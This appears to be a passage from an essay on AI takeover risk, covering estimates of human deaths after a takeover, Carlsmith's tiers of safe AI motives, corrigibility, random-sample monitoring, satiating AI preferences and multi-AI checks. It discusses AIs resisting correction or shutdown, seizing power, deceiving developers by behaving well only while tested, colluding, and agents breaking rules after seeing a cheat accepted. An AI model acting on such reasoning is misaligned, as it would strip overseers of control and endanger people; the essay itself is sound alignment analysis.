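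The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. If an AI had only the Sun's energy and gave people a trillionth of it, the Earth would get 1/450 of its present light and would freeze. People might still survive, because a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, and Yudkowsky puts the power that all human bodies run on at 800 billion watts. The AI could feed everyone in shelters with that much energy, if it also cared enough to build them.

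An AI with a whole galaxy could care much less about people and still leave the Earth its sunlight. If the galaxy had a hundred billion stars as bright as the Sun, the Earth's sunlight would be 4.5 parts in a thousand billion billion of its output. An AI that gave people a trillionth of that output would give them a tenth of the Sun's, or about 220 million times the light that reaches the Earth. If the AI had only the Sun, the same share would be too small to keep the Earth warm.

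The AI would have to decide what to do with the Earth before it had the galaxy, so people's fate could depend on whether it considered the resources it would have later. A patient AI might see leaving people their sunlight as a negligible sacrifice, but even a month's delay might seem a great loss to an impatient one. If sparing people delayed the AI enough that it lost a whole galaxy, it would be giving up a hundred billion suns. That might be only a billionth of everything within its reach, but the AI might still refuse if it put a fixed value on people instead of setting aside a share of its resources for them.

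Redwood Research adds two other cases in which a small motive would fail. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that none of them could risk losing. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, as human organisations rarely get round to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would be insufficient. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he estimates that there is about a 25 per cent chance of extinction and that, on average, about half of all people would die.

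Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the numbers are guesses. John Clark Levin disagrees about their pattern. He expects either few deaths or extinction, because an AI could rarely push people aside without a struggle. On average, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die in a takeover. If he is right, an AI's interest in winning could outweigh a small concern for human survival.

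### Lower bars

All these estimates suppose that an AI has already taken over. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for AI systems that don't take over. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, accepts that a slightly wrong goal could make the future worthless if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. But he denies that safety requires an AI whose goals people would trust it to pursue that hard.

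Each bar that developers might set asks for something different to transfer from training to situations in which the AI could overpower people.

| Bar | What has to transfer | What can be wrong without disaster |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that people trust to run the world | The right goals, through every change it makes to the world and to itself | Almost nothing |
| An AI that takes over but cares a little | Some care for existing people, in a form they can live with | Most of its other goals |
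| An AI that accepts correction | Willingness to let people stop or change it | Its goals, if people notice the fault in time |
| An AI that merely avoids seizing power | Refusal of every route to power that would work | Its goals and its attitude to being changed |
| Many AIs that people and other AIs check | Honest checking by enough of them, with faults that don't coincide | Some of the individual AIs |

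More love doesn't necessarily help with the bars below the first two. Carlsmith notes that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term goals, because it could probably achieve more good if fallible humans weren't in charge. Parents take charge of small children for the same reason. To accept correction, an AI would need a kind of restraint that parental love doesn't supply.

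### An AI that accepts correction

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI's willingness to be corrected matters more than whether it has a complete set of human values. If an AI let people fix its mistakes as they found them, people wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this willingness would be hard to preserve as the AI became more capable. Parental love is discouraging evidence here, since a mother wouldn't let anyone take away her love for her child.

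Carlsmith's answer is to rely on motives about actions instead of outcomes. A person who refuses to lie may refuse to tell one lie now even if this will lead them to tell five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could similarly reject any action that doesn't follow its instructions, even when obeying means that someone will switch it off. People's aversion to sex with their siblings is roughly this kind of motive, since it rules out an act without giving them something to maximise.

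Such motives may not need to be exactly right. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI might still refuse to lie in the cases that matter, just as two honest people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. He compares this to an image classifier that recognises nearly every photograph of a cat even though its concept of a cat is peculiar. The peculiarities would matter much more if someone used the classifier to search for the most cat-like image possible, because proxies tend to fail at extremes. Giving a lot of weight to a slightly wrong value could therefore be disastrous if that value is the AI's goal, but acceptable if it only limits what the AI will do.

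Carlsmith acknowledges serious difficulties. An AI that wanted something badly and refused to lie might find a way to take over without lying, or build a second AI that had no such scruples. If its aversion to lying were too weak, it would lie when the stakes were high enough, but an absolute aversion might make it obsessed with avoiding the smallest chance of a lie. A commenter on the essay adds that people's scruples depend on how they see themselves, whereas training mostly rewards AI systems for results, so a rule might remain superficial and separate from the system's real aims. The agents that broke a written rule after seeing one accepted cheat suggest that some current systems hold their rules this way.

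Transfer is also difficult because developers train an AI where it can't seize power and then rely on it where it might. Carlsmith thinks the gap between these settings could be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it was confined, then test it thoroughly at that level before using it. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, it couldn't distinguish tasks where it could misbehave undetected from those on which it was still being trained. But this wouldn't help if the AI was already behaving well only to mislead its developers. Carlsmith still finds relying on powerful AIs with strange motives extremely frightening, and he wants people to use earlier systems to find a better method.

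### An AI that merely avoids seizing power

People don't generally accept correction the way developers want an AI to. They resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them. Yet Carlsmith notes that people aren't currently trying to exterminate everyone whose values differ from theirs. An AI that wanted the wrong things and objected to being changed could likewise be safe for a time, as long as it didn't try to take control.

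In his account, whether an AI tries to take over depends on how much it wants power, how content it is with its legitimate options, how much it dislikes the actions required, and how much it fears failing. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so any desire for more resources would be enough to motivate it. For an AI of intermediate ability, a takeover would be risky, and moderate scruples together with good security might outweigh the temptation.

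Developers could also make the legitimate options more attractive. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems some of the unintended things they want, if these take few resources to provide and the systems haven't been caught behaving dangerously. For example, if an AI wanted a grader to give it a high score, the developer could provide one. This resembles paying a guard well enough that a bribe isn't tempting. The approach becomes less reliable as the AI grows more powerful, since the AI could then secure the score for itself and make sure nobody ever lowered it.

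Human restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone has had the chance to take over the world. Yudkowsky points out that we can't infer what someone would do with the universe from the fact that they have never asked for it. Parental restraint is better tested, since parents could harm their small children every day and nearly all don't. But that restraint comes from an intense attachment to one child. An AI that avoided seizing power only because a takeover looked risky would have no similar attachment to restrain it once the risk was gone.

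### Many AIs that check one another

People could also avoid depending on any one system. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) proposes competing AIs with different or partly overlapping goals, instead of a single fully aligned AI. Children have some protection like this. If a parent becomes dangerous, a grandparent, a teacher or the police may intervene. They can do so because no parent is much more powerful than all other adults together.

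The protection depends on the checkers failing independently. Suppose five AIs inspect a plan, and each has a one in ten chance of missing something dangerous. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it one time in ten. Companies often run many copies of the same model, and agents can pick up bad habits from one another, so the real chance of all five missing the danger could be much closer to one in ten.

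Even AIs with different faults might cooperate against people, or fight one another in ways that killed people as a side effect. Carlsmith says he has not yet seen a very strong argument that a balance of power would make imperfect values less dangerous, though many people expect it to. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for people in peacetime might not do so during a conflict if they were using land or energy it urgently needed to avoid defeat.
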